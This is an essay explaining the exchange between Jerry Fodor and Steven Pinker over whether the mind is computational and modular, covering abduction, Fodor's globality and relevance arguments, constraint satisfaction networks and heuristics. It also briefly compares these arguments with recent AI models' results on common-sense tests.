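# Jerry Fodor versus Steven Pinker on how the mind works

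## The exchange and the ideas it takes for granted

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the human mind is a system of computing organs, which natural selection shaped to solve problems that mattered to our foraging ancestors. The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked this view in a review and then in a short book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Pinker answered the book in 2005 in the journal *Mind & Language*, and Fodor replied in the same issue. The two disagreed about how much of thinking is computation, whether reasoning divides into specialised systems as perception seems to, and what psychologists can learn from evolutionary theory.

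Pinker was surprised that Fodor, a likely ally, thought *How the Mind Works* was "wrong, wrong, wrong" (Pinker's words). Pinker writes in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that Fodor had done more than anyone to defend the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is the rule-governed transformation of mental representations, or inner symbols that stand for things. Fodor's most influential book, *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), argued that the mind has distinct faculties rather than being one all-purpose learning device. He also believed that people have a great deal of innate mental structure, and was willing to consider the idea that a newborn already has 50,000 concepts. Rey (2018) mentions a 2016 poll that ranked him first among philosophers of mind since the Second World War.

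Fodor's 2000 book is less surprising given what he had said in 1983. As Wilson (2004) explains in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do*, Fodor had divided the mind into input systems, such as vision, and central systems, which form beliefs and make plans. He thought psychologists had a real chance of explaining the input systems in computational terms, but that the prospects for the central systems were dismal. Wilson reads the 2000 book as doing little more than spelling out this pessimism. Collins (2001) remarks in *Fodor Encapsulated* that the worry was an old one, though easy to miss for anyone who had not reached the end of *The Modularity of Mind*. Pinker, by contrast, thinks Fodor worked with a broad notion of computation for decades and exchanged it for a much narrower one in 2000.

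### Five texts in eight years

Pinker wrote *How the Mind Works* for general readers. It is more than six hundred pages long and covers vision, reasoning, the emotions, family and sexual relations, humour and the meaning of life. Fodor's review, *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism*, appeared in the *London Review of Books* on 22 January 1998. It also covered Henry Plotkin's *Evolution in Mind* (1997), a shorter book that argues for a similar view and is closer to a textbook. "Psychological Darwinism" is Fodor's name for the view that innate mental structure is an adaptation, something natural selection produced because it helped its owners reproduce. Fodor begins by calling the two books probably the best statement in print of an important contemporary view of the mind, and he thinks Pinker is at times an exceptional expositor, but the rest of the review is much less friendly.

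Fodor's review deals with computation and modules in a few paragraphs and spends most of its space on evolution. His 2000 book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way: The Scope and Limits of Computational Psychology*, shifts the emphasis to a dense, technical argument about what computation can and cannot do. The polemic against evolutionary psychology (the programme of explaining mental traits as adaptations to ancestral life) is mainly in the fifth chapter, which according to Collins draws largely on the review. Wilson thinks the polemic logically rests on what Fodor says about computation and modules, and that those are the parts worth a philosopher's time.

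Pinker's February 2005 article answers the 2000 book and addresses the review only indirectly, through that one chapter. Pinker mentions Plotkin in a footnote but otherwise leaves him out, since Fodor had concentrated on *How the Mind Works*. He jokes that the obvious title for his essay would have been *Yes, It Does!* but that *No One Ever Said it Did* fits better, because he believes Fodor had refuted a theory nobody holds. The article fills the first twenty-four pages of the issue. Fodor's *Reply to Steven Pinker* fills the next eight, according to the reference list in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider 2008), a later analysis of the 2000 book.

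### Reasoning by form alone

Both men start from an idea that Fodor calls mechanical rationality. In the review he introduces it with the sentence "John swims and Mary drinks". If this sentence is true, then "John swims" is true as well. We can tell this from the sentence's form, without knowing anything about John or swimming, because any two sentences joined by "and" each follow from the whole. So an engineer can build a device that detects an "and" between two sentences and writes out the first. The device has no grasp of meaning, but it will never pass from a truth to a falsehood by doing this. Fodor credits the mathematician Alan Turing with noticing that a machine can carry out any inference that depends on form in this sense, and calls it the most important thing that has happened in cognitive science.

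The computational theory of mind extends the idea from sentences to thoughts by supposing that thoughts also have parts in some arrangement. Collins gives the example of Smith, who believes that A and B. According to the theory, Smith has a complex symbol in his head, with one part for A and another for B, and a process that responds only to the symbol's structure can produce the belief that A. In Collins's more everyday example, Smith wants to stay dry, believes that his umbrella will keep him dry, and goes for the umbrella. TheTheory treats the desire and the belief as symbols whose structure causes the movement, and because the structure mirrors the content, the movement is also reasonable. Pinker values the theory for the same reason, since it explains how matter can be intelligent without a soul to direct it.

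This structure is usually called "syntax", a term that covers slightly more here than it does in a grammar book. "Dog" and "tree" are both nouns, so a process that registered only grammatical category could not distinguish a thought about dogs from a thought about trees. Ludwig and Schneider therefore count as syntactic both a symbol's grammatical properties and whatever else makes it that symbol and not another. They exclude its meaning. A machine can infer "John swims" from "John swims and Mary drinks" using syntax alone, but it cannot determine from syntax whether John actually swims.

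The Turing machine, an imaginary computer also named after Turing, comes up throughout the exchange. It has a control unit and an endless tape of squares, each of which can hold one symbol from a fixed set. At each step the control unit reads one square. Depending on the symbol there and its own current state, it can change state, write or erase a symbol, and move one square left or right. This is slow, but most theorists believe that a Turing machine can compute anything that any physically possible machine could compute by working on discrete symbols and finishing in a finite number of steps.

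Fodor and Pinker disagree about how much of this picture belongs to the theory of mind. Fodor means classical computation, which responds only to the internal structure of each representation, not to its surroundings. Pinker uses a looser definition, under which a system computes if its representations cause further representations in a way that mirrors logic, statistics or the laws of cause and effect. He includes slide rules and machines that do many things in parallel.

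### Modules, and why the moon still looks big

The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, even to Fodor, who knows that its size is the same. "My visual perception module gets fooled, but I don't," he writes in the review. Many illusions persist even when the viewer knows better, and they are the standard evidence for what he calls modules.

A module in Fodor's sense is a special-purpose mental system that works largely on its own, using its own store of information. His usual example is the system that turns the flat pattern of light on the retina into a stable three-dimensional scene. In 1983 Fodor also described modules as innate and hardwired, among other features, but he singled out encapsulation as "the essence of their modularity", a phrase that *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (2025) quotes. An encapsulated system cannot use most of the information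 in the rest of the mind. In the 2000 book, he defines encapsulation by cases in which a piece of information would help a creature with two kinds of task, but the creature reliably uses it for one kind and seems unable to use it for the other. For example, Fodor's knowledge of astronomy helps him say how big the moon is but doesn't affect how big it looks to him.

Language offers a similar case, which Pinker supplies. "Ashley said that Sue will leave yesterday" sounds like a contradiction, although it has a sensible reading on which yesterday is when Ashley spoke. The reader's good sense would favour that reading, but the system that works out the structure of the sentence has trouble delivering it. (Pinker adds that few specialists think this system as sealed off as Fodor did, and that Fodor was probably not completely wrong.)

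Fodor places the central system outside the modules. Ludwig and Schneider describe it as the place where information from the different senses comes together and where people deliberate and plan what to do. Massive modularity is the thesis that the mind has little or no central system and consists mostly or wholly of modules, even for reasoning. Fodor attributes this thesis to Pinker, who accepts specialised systems for reasoning but denies that they need to be encapsulated.

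### Abduction

Most everyday inferences can go wrong, unlike the inference from "John swims and Mary drinks" to "John swims". Someone who sees a wet street in the morning will probably conclude that it rained overnight, unless they also see that the roofs are dry, know that a street-cleaning lorry usually comes by on Tuesdays, or heard talk yesterday of a burst main. They draw the conclusion that best explains the wet street given everything else they believe. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

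Pinker complains that Fodor never clearly defines abduction in the 2000 book, but the review contains a usable definition. Abduction is finding the new beliefs that are best confirmed on balance, given what a person now perceives and remembers. By "best confirmed" Fodor means roughly the strongest and simplest relevant beliefs that fit with as many of the person's existing beliefs as possible. Simplicity in this sense is a global property because it depends on a whole system of beliefs. One cannot detect it by examining a single sentence, as one can detect an "and". Fodor's chief argument against treating the whole mind as a classical computer is that classical computation cannot respond to global properties.

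### Innate structure

Nativism is the view that much of the mind's structure is innate. Its rival is the empiricism of Locke and Hume, on which the mind starts as a blank slate and acquires its structure by detecting regularities in experience. Fodor guessed in 1998 that most cognitive scientists were still empiricists of some sort, many of them without noticing. He placed himself, Pinker and Plotkin in a minority whose views went back to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work on syntax some forty years earlier, and called their shared position the New Rationalism.

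Fodor cites the same evidence for nativism that Pinker does. Experiments with infants suggest that much of what the modules contain is there from the start, and all human languages resemble one another in deep and unexpected ways. Fodor recommends both books without reservation on this subject. But nativism is a claim about what people have at birth and leaves open how they came to have it, so a nativist need not have any view about natural selection.

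### What Pinker claimed and what Fodor granted

Pinker sums up *How the Mind Works* in three claims. The first is that mental life is computation. On this view, beliefs are information, thinking is the processing of that information, and desires work by feedback, in which the agent registers a gap between the way things are and a goal and acts to close it. Some of his best examples come from vision. Countless solid objects could cast the same flat image on the retina, so the visual system has to pick the most likely one, and it uses differences in shade as clues to the angle of a surface. Dark blush on the sides of the nose exploits this by making them seem to lie at a shallower angle to the light, so the nose looks narrower.

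Pinker's next claim is that the mind is specialised. He doubts that a few general principles, such as learning or a large brain, could account for human behaviour, and he proposes some two dozen faculties and emotions, each with its own job. He compares them to the organs of the body, which share tissues and act on one another. Most people love their siblings without wanting to have sex with them, and may want to have sex with an attractive stranger they do not love. Pinker says that explaining this requires distinguishing kinds of relationship, which a psychology with only one general "positive affect" cannot do.

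Finally, Pinker holds that evolution made the organs of computation good at whatever raised our ancestors' chances of reproducing, which explains some of our stranger habits. For example, he argues that people fear snakes more than driving without a seatbelt because the fear evolved in a world unlike the one they now live in.

Fodor counts four claims where Pinker counts three, because Fodor lists innateness and adaptation separately. Pinker treats evolution as the source of innate structure and groups the two together. The difference matters because Fodor accepts innateness but says he does not "believe a word" of the story about selfish genes, the idea that minds are built to spread their owners' genes.

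Fodor partly accepts the other claims too. He writes that if we were asked now what we had found out about thinking, Turing's theory of computation would be by far the best answer we could give, but he denies that it covers everything. He also accepts modules for perception and language, but not for the whole mind, because something has to put their results together and he cannot see how that could be another module. For example, when the moon looks larger near the horizon, something other than the visual module has to recognize that it has not grown.

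Fodor thinks these refusals are connected. If all mental computation is local, meaning that it depends only on the structure of the representation being processed, then the mind needs to be massively modular, because local computation is sufficient within modules. And if the mind is a large collection of innate modules, each containing detailed information about its own subject, then it must have evolved gradually under selection, because so much accurate detail could not have got into the brain by luck. He concludes that a reader who doubts psychological Darwinism should also doubt massive modularity.

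## Whether computation can respond to a whole system of beliefs

Fodor's case against Pinker depends on the claim that local computation fails for thinking outside the modules. This was little more than a suspicion in his 1998 review, but he argues for it in his 2000 book, using a trip to Chicago as his main example.

### No wind tomorrow

Suppose someone plans to sail to Chicago and then learns that there will be no wind tomorrow. The news complicates their plan, but it would hardly matter if they had planned to drive. The thought is the same in both cases, so according to the computational theory it consists of the same inner symbols with the same syntax. Fodor concludes that "the complexity of a thought is not intrinsic". Unlike the thought's syntax, its complexity depends on the person's other thoughts.

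Ludwig and Schneider reconstruct the argument in ten steps, which come down to these:

1. How much a new belief complicates a plan or a theory affects what people go on to think.
2. If the classical theory is true, only a belief's syntax can have such effects, and a belief has the same syntax in every context.
3. So whatever determines how much a belief complicates things must also be the same in every context.
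4. A property that is the same in every context can only add or subtract a constant amount of complexity.
5. But "no wind tomorrow" adds a lot of complexity to one plan and almost none to another.
6. So the classical theory is false as an account of the whole mind.

Ludwig and Schneider explain why letting a thought's syntax vary with the plan it belongs to would be a poor way to solve the problem. Psychologists want general laws about what a given thought does in different people with different plans. If the thought became a different symbol in each plan, there would be no single symbol for those laws to describe.

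Fodor also considers a looser, minimal version of the computational theory. In his strict version, a representation's effects in the mind depend only on its essential properties, which it has by itself. In the minimal version, they can also depend on its syntactic relations to other representations. "No wind tomorrow" could then have one effect alongside a sailing plan and another alongside a driving plan, so the argument above would not apply.

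The problem with the minimal version is how much the machine might have to process at once. A classical machine responds to structure inside a representation, so it can register a relation between two thoughts only by treating them as parts of one larger representation. This is easy for a short travel plan. But simplicity is a global property, so the machine might have to process a person's whole stock of beliefs whenever it evaluated a new one. Pinker paraphrases the worry as the machine needing to process an implausibly large database all at once. Fodor therefore thinks that the strict version cannot respond to global properties and that the minimal version could do so only in a way no real mind could manage.

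### Constant contributions and varying effects

Ludwig and Schneider think step 4 is false, and their best evidence is an example from Fodor's own book, which he credits to Paolo Casalegno. In the example, a text is odd if it has an odd number of words and even otherwise. Adding "John loves Mary", which has three words, makes a seven-word text even and an eight-word text odd. The sentence's effect depends on the context, but it contributes three words each time, and having three words is a syntactic property.

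Fodor accepts all of this about word counts but denies that simplicity works the same way. He argues that a representation contributes the same syntactic structure to every context, whereas a thought does not contribute the same complexity to every theory. He seems to be comparing the wrong things. Whether adding the sentence makes a text's word count odd or even also depends on the text. The complexity added to the sailing plan corresponds to the change from odd to even, which is the result of the contribution, and Fodor has treated it as the contribution itself.

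Physics has many similar cases. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon barely changes its size, but adding it to a star on the brink of collapse could have an enormous effect, even though the gram has the same mass in both places.

Ludwig and Schneider also think Fodor's definition of simplicity defeats his argument. He defines a belief's simplicity as whatever determines how much the belief complicates any theory it is added to. A property that does this for every theory must belong to the belief whatever theory it is in. So the property is constant by Fodor's definition, but its effects vary in his sailing example. This contradicts step 4, according to which a constant property cannot have varying effects.

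They try to repair Fodor's argument, since their objection might seem to exploit only a careless phrase. Perhaps he was assuming that a belief is simple or complex in the same sense as a plan, and that their amounts of complexity add up. They doubt the first assumption, because a plan can be complex by having many steps, while a belief about the wind has no steps. Even if one sense of "simple" covers both, the amounts need not add up. In their counterexample, the parts are squares, and a shape is simpler the fewer sides it has. The square always has four sides, but fitting it into the notch of a six-sided L leaves a shape with four sides, while adding it to a different shape increases the number of sides.

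Still, the sailing case differs from the word-count case. We know what a sentence contributes to a text's word count and the rule for combining it with the rest of the text, but nobody has a comparable account of what a belief contributes to the simplicity of everything a person believes. Ludwig and Schneider do not claim to have one. They regard it as an empirical question whether the intrinsic properties of beliefs are enough, and they think it likely, because scientists have not so far needed any basic law that mentions only a thing's relations to other things. Kepler's laws, for instance, are about planets, and whether a body is a planet depends on how it relates to a star, but physicists later explained those laws by deeper ones that do not mention planets. This is decent evidence about physics, but it is harder to say whether it carries over to belief.

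So the argument fails as a proof that classical computation cannot respond to global properties, but Fodor can still say that nobody has shown how it does. His 2005 reply to Pinker seems to take this weaker line. There he says that his book diagnoses "a pattern of failures" and treats the pattern as glaringly obvious. Ludwig and Schneider, who quote the remark, observe that it makes the argument sound like an induction. On that reading, psychologists have repeatedly failed to explain central thinking in classical terms, so they will probably keep failing. But in the book, Fodor presents step 4 as something readers can see is true without knowing this history.

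If Fodor is inferring from past failures that computation cannot respond to a whole system of beliefs, a single working model that does so would greatly weaken his argument.

### Pinker on Turing machines

Pinker's charge that Fodor refuted a theory nobody holds rests on a definition in Fodor's 2000 book. Fodor treats the computational theory as the claim that the architecture of human cognition is interestingly like that of Turing's kind of computer. But Turing invented his machine for a mathematical proof, not as a model of the mind. It reads one symbol at a time, so it isn't even sensitive to the structure of a sentence unless someone programs it to imitate a system that is. Pinker doubts that Fodor thinks human memory is like a tape divided into squares, even in the language system, which Fodor does think is computational.

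Perhaps Fodor meant only that minds can compute the same things as Turing machines. Pinker thinks nobody would defend this version either, because it would let minds compute far too much. Linguists assume that the possible human languages are a tiny fraction of the languages a Turing machine could generate. Otherwise, children could never work out which language their parents were speaking.

This is a fair complaint about Fodor's wording, but it does not refute the globality argument. None of the argument's six steps mentions a tape. They require only that mental processes respond to the internal structure of representations, which many psychologists accept without ever having thought of the mind as a Turing machine.

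Pinker does better when he considers what local operations can achieve together. He thinks Fodor describes computers at the level of "bare metal", the elementary steps built into the hardware, and ignores the layers of software on top. A search engine, for example, goes through web pages in advance and builds a database of the words on each page and the links between pages. When someone types in a query, the engine uses the database to find the page most likely to be relevant. That result depends on the whole Web, but the engine reaches it through small local steps.

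If Fodor meant that no classical machine could respond to a global property, the search engine is a counterexample. It is weaker evidence against the claim that no such machine could do so in the way people do and as fast as they do, and Pinker is not sure which claim Fodor was making. The search engine is also a poor model of memory, as Pinker accepts, because people do not look things up in a huge index compiled beforehand.

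Pinker replies to the sailing example that even the stupidest reasoning system would have instructions to test for wind before sailing and not to bother before driving. That is true, but such a system works because a programmer already knew that sailing requires wind. If the news had instead been that Chicago was closing its harbour for an air show, a sailor would see the problem at once, but a programmer would probably not have written a test for air shows. Fodor wants to know how the sailor recognises that the news is relevant.

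### Networks that settle into an answer

Pinker's more ambitious reply is that a suitable kind of computer already exists. A soap film stretched across a loop of wire takes the shape with the smallest area, although each molecule only pulls on its neighbours and nothing measures the whole surface. A constraint satisfaction network does something similar with hypotheses. Each node stands for a hypothesis and has a value for how likely that hypothesis is. Links between nodes record which hypotheses support each other and which conflict. The nodes repeatedly adjust their values together until the network stops changing.

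*How the Mind Works* uses the example of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people can see in two ways, with one corner or another at the front. No single line determines which way they see it. Pinker uses a network, adapted from work by Feldman and Ballard in 1982, in which each node represents a guess about part of the drawing, such as "corner G is hidden" or "corner G is closer than corner H". Nodes excite each other if their guesses fit the same cube and inhibit each other if they don't. The network ends up with a consistent cube, although no node represents the whole drawing and checks the others against it.

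A smaller network with invented numbers illustrates this. It has two nodes for each reading of the cube. "G is hidden" and "H is closer" belong to one reading, "G is showing" and "G is closer" to the other. Links between nodes of the same reading have a strength of +1, and links between nodes of rival readings have a strength of -0.5. At each pass, every node multiplies the value of each node it is linked to by the strength of the link, and sums the results. It then adds half the total to its own value, which never goes below 0 or above 1.

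All the nodes start at 0.5 except "G is hidden", which starts at 0.6. In the first pass, this node gains 0.5 from its partner and loses 0.25 to each of its two rivals, so it stays at 0.6. "H is closer" gains 0.6 and loses 0.5, so it rises by half the difference, to 0.55. Each rival node gains 0.5 and loses 0.55, so it falls to 0.475, and the gap between the rivals and the other two nodes then widens with every pass.

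| Pass | G is hidden | H is closer | G is showing | G is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.719 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Further passes change nothing. A lead of 0.1 in one node determined the network's interpretation of the whole drawing, although each node used only its own links. Without that lead, all four nodes would have stayed at 0.5.

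The same network illustrates Ludwig and Schneider's point about step 4. Suppose the network has already settled on the other reading, with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and something raises the value of "G is hidden" by 0.1. On the next pass, that value drops back to 0. The same increase determined the outcome when the network was undecided, but it has no lasting effect here, even though the links have not changed.

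Pinker thinks such networks can handle reasoning as well as vision. In an ordinary computer, a program finds an item by its address or file name. In a network, a concept in one set of beliefs can directly activate its counterpart in another set because the two overlap in content. For example, someone who thinks of mercury as a liquid may be reminded of water. They know that water is liquid only at certain temperatures, so they may infer that the same is true of mercury, and that a metal can be solid or liquid depending on its temperature.

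The network also bears on Fodor's worry that a computation would have to take in too much at once. Its links are relations between representations, so it is closer to his minimal version than to his strict one, and in a sense it does process everything at once. But it needs no central processor to take everything in, because each node interacts with its own neighbours while the others do the same, roughly as neurons do. Such a network does not show that a strictly classical machine can respond to global properties. It offers a way for the mind to be computational without being such a machine, which is all Pinker had claimed.

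### Where the links come from

A network of four nodes is easy to wire up by hand. The builder already knows that a corner cannot be both hidden and visible, and sets the links accordingly. The network then finds the most coherent set of guesses, given the builder's decisions about which guesses are relevant to which others.

Even a person with only 10,000 beliefs has 49,995,000 pairs of beliefs. The number alone is not a serious objection, since most pairs are unrelated and a brain has room for far more connections than that. But something has to determine which pairs matter and how much. Pinker suggests that different combinations of innate tuning, experience of what goes with what, and deduction could set the links. Innate tuning is plausible for the corners of solid objects but much less so for harbours and air shows. Experience can link things that a person has met together, but people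 often connect things they have never put together before. For example, someone puzzled by a wet street may hear that a film crew is working nearby and realise that the crew has hosed the street down. Deduction could supply that link, but only after the person had thought to consider the film crew and the street together.

Links between pairs of beliefs are not always enough either. "No wind tomorrow" makes a journey harder if the traveller is sailing, so a fixed link between "no wind" and "hard journey" will be wrong when the traveller is not. The network could instead link a node for sailing without wind to "hard journey". But 10,000 beliefs form about 167 billion sets of three, and the network cannot have a node for every combination that might matter.

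The network still has some value as a reply, because if the right links are in place, purely local operations can find the most coherent overall interpretation, which Fodor said classical computation could not do. But this does not explain how the right links got there. That is largely the relevance problem, which is how a mind finds the few beliefs that bear on the matter at hand. Ludwig and Schneider complain that Pinker conflates this problem with the globality argument, though they admit that Fodor's writing encourages this. Pinker accepts that a network needs some principle for grouping beliefs that are relevant to each other, and he looks to the mind's specialised faculties to provide one.

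The best-known networks of this kind are those of the connectionist school, whose nodes mostly stand for simple features. Fodor called connectionism "simply hopeless". Rey (2018) recounts in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that connectionist models could not explain why thoughts come in systematic families. Anyone who can think "I'll leave if he speaks" can also think "I'll speak if he leaves", and an unordered set of active features does not distinguish the two. Pinker had made similar criticisms and agreed with Fodor about those models. He put his hopes in hybrids, which combine a network's ability to find related content with a symbol system's ability to handle structure, and he pointed out that Fodor had not shown such hybrids to be impossible.

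### Computers and common sense

In his 1998 review, Fodor wrote that the computers people then knew how to build glaringly lacked common sense. This was fair at the time but is now badly out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, developed from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, although their average fell to about 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repetition and every close variant. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On the visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting tangled loops, the best of six models solved 10.6 per cent, while people averaged 96.1 per cent. Fodor had expected computation to succeed at perception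 and fail at common sense. The models are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text and images, and they are much closer to the connectionist systems that both men distrusted than to Fodor's classical machine. Their success greatly weakens any argument from past failures that computers cannot bring wide background knowledge to bear on a question, but it gives little support to the classical theory, because these systems are not classical. Fodor wrote in 2000 that cognitive science needed a different architecture to explain abduction and that nobody had "the slightest idea" what it should be. Engineers have since found an architecture that can do much of what abduction requires, but that does not tell us whether human brains do it the same way.

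## How a mind finds what is relevant

The right links are hard to put in place because almost any belief can turn out to matter to almost any other. In 1983, Fodor called this feature of thinking "isotropy". In an example from Ludwig and Schneider, cold weather reminds someone of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony because they first heard it on a very cold day. Nobody could have worked out that link from the meaning of "cold". Yet people often find such links in a moment, without going through everything they know.

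The globality argument was about what syntax can determine, so if it had succeeded, extra computing time would have made no difference. The relevance problem is all about time. Suppose a woman knows that her neighbour's car is at the garage and that he has a hospital appointment at nine. Neither fact affects her own morning, but together they suggest that she should offer him a lift. A machine with 10,000 beliefs could find such a connection by checking every combination of them. If each check took a thousandth of a second, it would get through the single beliefs in ten seconds, but it would need nearly fourteen hours for the pairs and more than five years for the sets of three. A brain can make many checks at once, but the number of combinations grows so fast that parallel checking would only postpone the difficulty.

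Ludwig and Schneider fault Pinker for merging the two problems, which Fodor argues for in separate chapters of his 2000 book. They think the relevance problem would remain even if the globality argument failed. But they regard it as a puzzle for psychologists to work on, not a reason to abandon the computational theory, because nobody has shown that a fast enough method is impossible.

### Taking Jones's advice

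People who lack the time to consider everything can use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer from a little information. Fodor accepts that heuristics might create the appearance of successful abduction, but he thinks that choosing the right heuristic is often as hard as the original problem. Pinker quotes at length his example of potato futures, contracts to buy or sell potatoes later at an agreed price. Whether they are a good investment depends on the whole state of the market. If Jones recommends them, the investor can instead ask whether to do as Jones says, which looks easier. But the answer depends on what else the investor believes about Jones, and on whether Jones is worth listening to about money. The investor could adopt a rule about when to trust advisers, but would then have to decide whether to follow that rule. Fodor sees no sign that the range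 of relevant considerations narrows with each higher-level rule.

Pinker replies that Fodor assumes investors choose reliably. He mentions the dot-com bubble and points out that people invest in what everyone else is buying, what a brother-in-law recommends, or what a confident stranger is selling over the telephone. Someone can apply such a rule without first judging, in light of everything they believe, whether it suits the occasion, so the regress never starts. Following these rules leads to bad investments, and Pinker thinks people's mistakes are what one would expect if they relied on a few handy cues.

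Potato futures are a poor test of common sense, though, because professionals struggle with them too. People do better in ordinary life. The woman may well think of offering her neighbour a lift, even though no familiar rule of thumb connects cars at the garage with hospital appointments, but she may also think of it too late. Pinker is right that Fodor offers no evidence that people do better than heuristics would, but Pinker does not describe any heuristics that would perform as well as people do.

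Reviewing a book by the psychologist Robert Kurzban in the London Review of Books in 2011, Fodor still insisted that people are very often rational and successful when a lot is at stake. His example was that someone who believes P and believes Q will quite reliably infer "P and Q". But this inference depends on form alone, so a Turing machine can draw it, and people's success at it is no evidence of how well they do at abduction.

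### One head or thousands

Most of Fodor's examples of abduction come from the history of science. He alludes to Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, philosophers who held that a person's beliefs form a connected whole and that evidence bears on them together. In Pinker's example of such connections, a definition of art may depend on whether every culture has art, which may depend on how early people began to make it, which may depend on the radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. So if physicists revised their account of radioactive decay, someone might have reason to revise the definition of art.

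Pinker thinks such cases are a poor guide to how a single mind works. A person using common sense has one brain and a few seconds, while thousands of scientists may work on a problem for centuries, with mathematics, instruments, journals and rivals looking for their mistakes. Historians then record the successes and tend to leave out false starts such as phlogiston and cold fusion.

Fodor anticipated this objection and answered that it was "wildly implausible" that the structure of human cognition had changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this answer a startling non sequitur, and it does miss the point. It would refute the claim that scientists have a new kind of mind, but Pinker argues that they have ordinary minds and a great deal of help.

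Fodor could have given a better answer. Even with journals, an individual has to think of radioactive decay and cave paintings together at some stage. Pinker doubts that an ordinary person would realise unprompted that metals need not be solid, yet in his mercury example a few pages later, someone reaches almost the same conclusion. But scientists can take years to make such a connection, and many of their guesses fail. Their successes are evidence that people can connect distant beliefs, but not that they can do so reliably in a few seconds.

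### Dividing up the subject matter

Another way to shorten a search is to keep most beliefs out of it. An encapsulated module does this automatically. In his 1998 review, Fodor grants that a mind made of such modules might need only Turing's kind of computation.

Pinker expects his organs of computation to reduce the work similarly. He thinks people understand physical objects, living things, minds and artefacts through different core assumptions, which lead them to useful questions. To predict how a rock will bounce, they consider its size and shape. To find out what a plant does, they test its juices and fibres, and to predict what other people will do, they ask about their opinions and wants. The assumptions also keep them from pursuing irrelevant questions, such as what a rock thinks or what a piece of chair looks like under a microscope.

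Fodor replies that a mind divided up like this would still need the ability it was meant to replace, because something has to send each problem to the right module. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, illustrates the argument with an imaginary mind that has only two modules, one for triangles and one for squares. Each module responds only to representations that carry its mark, so something has to add the marks first. If a single mechanism adds both marks, it handles both shapes and is less specialised than the modules it serves, so the mind is not modular throughout. If there are two mechanisms, one for each mark, something has to send each of them the right representations, and the same choice between one mechanism and two comes up again.

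The senses could end this regress for triangles and squares, but Fodor doubts they could for everything people think about. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have proposed a system for detecting cheats, people who take a benefit without giving what they owe in return. Before this system can operate, something has to recognise that an exchange is taking place. Suppose one man hands another a twenty-pound note. He may be buying a lamp, repaying a loan, giving a present or acting in a play, and the movement of the note looks the same in each case.

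The argument about triangles and squares refutes only the claim that every part of the mind is equally specialised, and Clarke points out that Cosmides and Tooby never ruled out general-purpose parts. He also doubts that recognising an exchange takes anything like reasoning, since a customer at a used-car lot does not have to work out that she is in a situation where people cheat. But Fodor had told him by e-mail in 2002 that abduction need not involve explicit thought. Some process produces the customer's recognition even if it is effortless, and Fodor wants to know what that process is.

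Fodor wrote that nobody had any idea how people work out which events are social exchanges. Pinker replies that psychologists have had some idea since 1944, when Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people automatically see certain moving shapes as agents trying to help or hurt each other. So simple visual cues can trigger at least some social understanding. Fodor had objected that relying on such cues would be a return to British empiricism, which evolutionary psychologists claim to reject. But as Pinker observes, this is only a complaint that they have strayed from an orthodoxy.

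A system that can recognise helping and hurting may still be unable to recognise the purchase of a lamp. Pinker accepts that movement is not the main way people recognise an exchange, and he suggests that systems pass information to one another. For example, a system that infers people's goals from their behaviour might pass its results to the system for social exchange, and some systems might supply several others with information about objects, bodies or actions. This would stop Fodor's regress, because the chain begins with the senses and each later system works on the output of earlier ones. Pinker does not show that such a chain could distinguish a repaid loan from a gift.

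### Who corrects the moon?

Even if every problem reached the right system, something would still have to combine the results. Fodor's example is the moon, which looks bigger near the horizon. In the review, he asks of the self that corrects this misleading impression, "who is this I?" He thinks that if a community of computers lives in his head, somebody had better be in charge of it.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends modular models of the mind, proposes in *Author's Response* that natural-language sentences combine the modules' results. Someone who says "The moon looks bigger tonight, but it's the same size" puts what they see and what they know into one sentence. This would give the results a common format, but it would not explain why the speaker thought of the moon's real size and not of the tides.

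In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, Kurzban argues that no part of the mind is in charge. He describes the mind as a bundle of modules that compete to control a "press secretary", which presents the winning module's view as the person's own. In his view, people can contradict themselves because different modules hold the conflicting beliefs. Fodor objects in his 2011 review that this leaves unclear why someone who believes P and believes Q usually also believes "P and Q". He thinks there must be an executive that finds both beliefs on the person's list of beliefs and adds "P and Q" to it.

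An executive like that would face the relevance problem too. If it joined every pair of 10,000 beliefs, it would add nearly 50 million new ones, most of them useless, such as the belief that Paris is in France and the milk has gone off. It would have to join only the pairs worth joining, and positing an executive does not explain how it would pick them. Fodor's executive also sounds more like one of Pinker's organs than like a self, since Fodor calls it "an inference-making organ" and Pinker's list of mental faculties includes one for reasoning about logic.

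### Specialised but open

Pinker says that his systems can use information from outside their own subject, although they are biased to consider some kinds before others. This protects him from Fodor's objections to encapsulated modules, but it seems to give up what made those modules attractive, because a system that can consult any belief may have to consult them all.

The order of search matters, however. Suppose a system can reach all 10,000 beliefs but first checks the 200 about its own subject, again at a thousandth of a second each. If it finds an answer among those 200 in 95% of searches, those searches take at most a fifth of a second and the rest take up to ten seconds. The average is less than 0.7 seconds. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a system can save most of the search time without being cut off from any of its beliefs.

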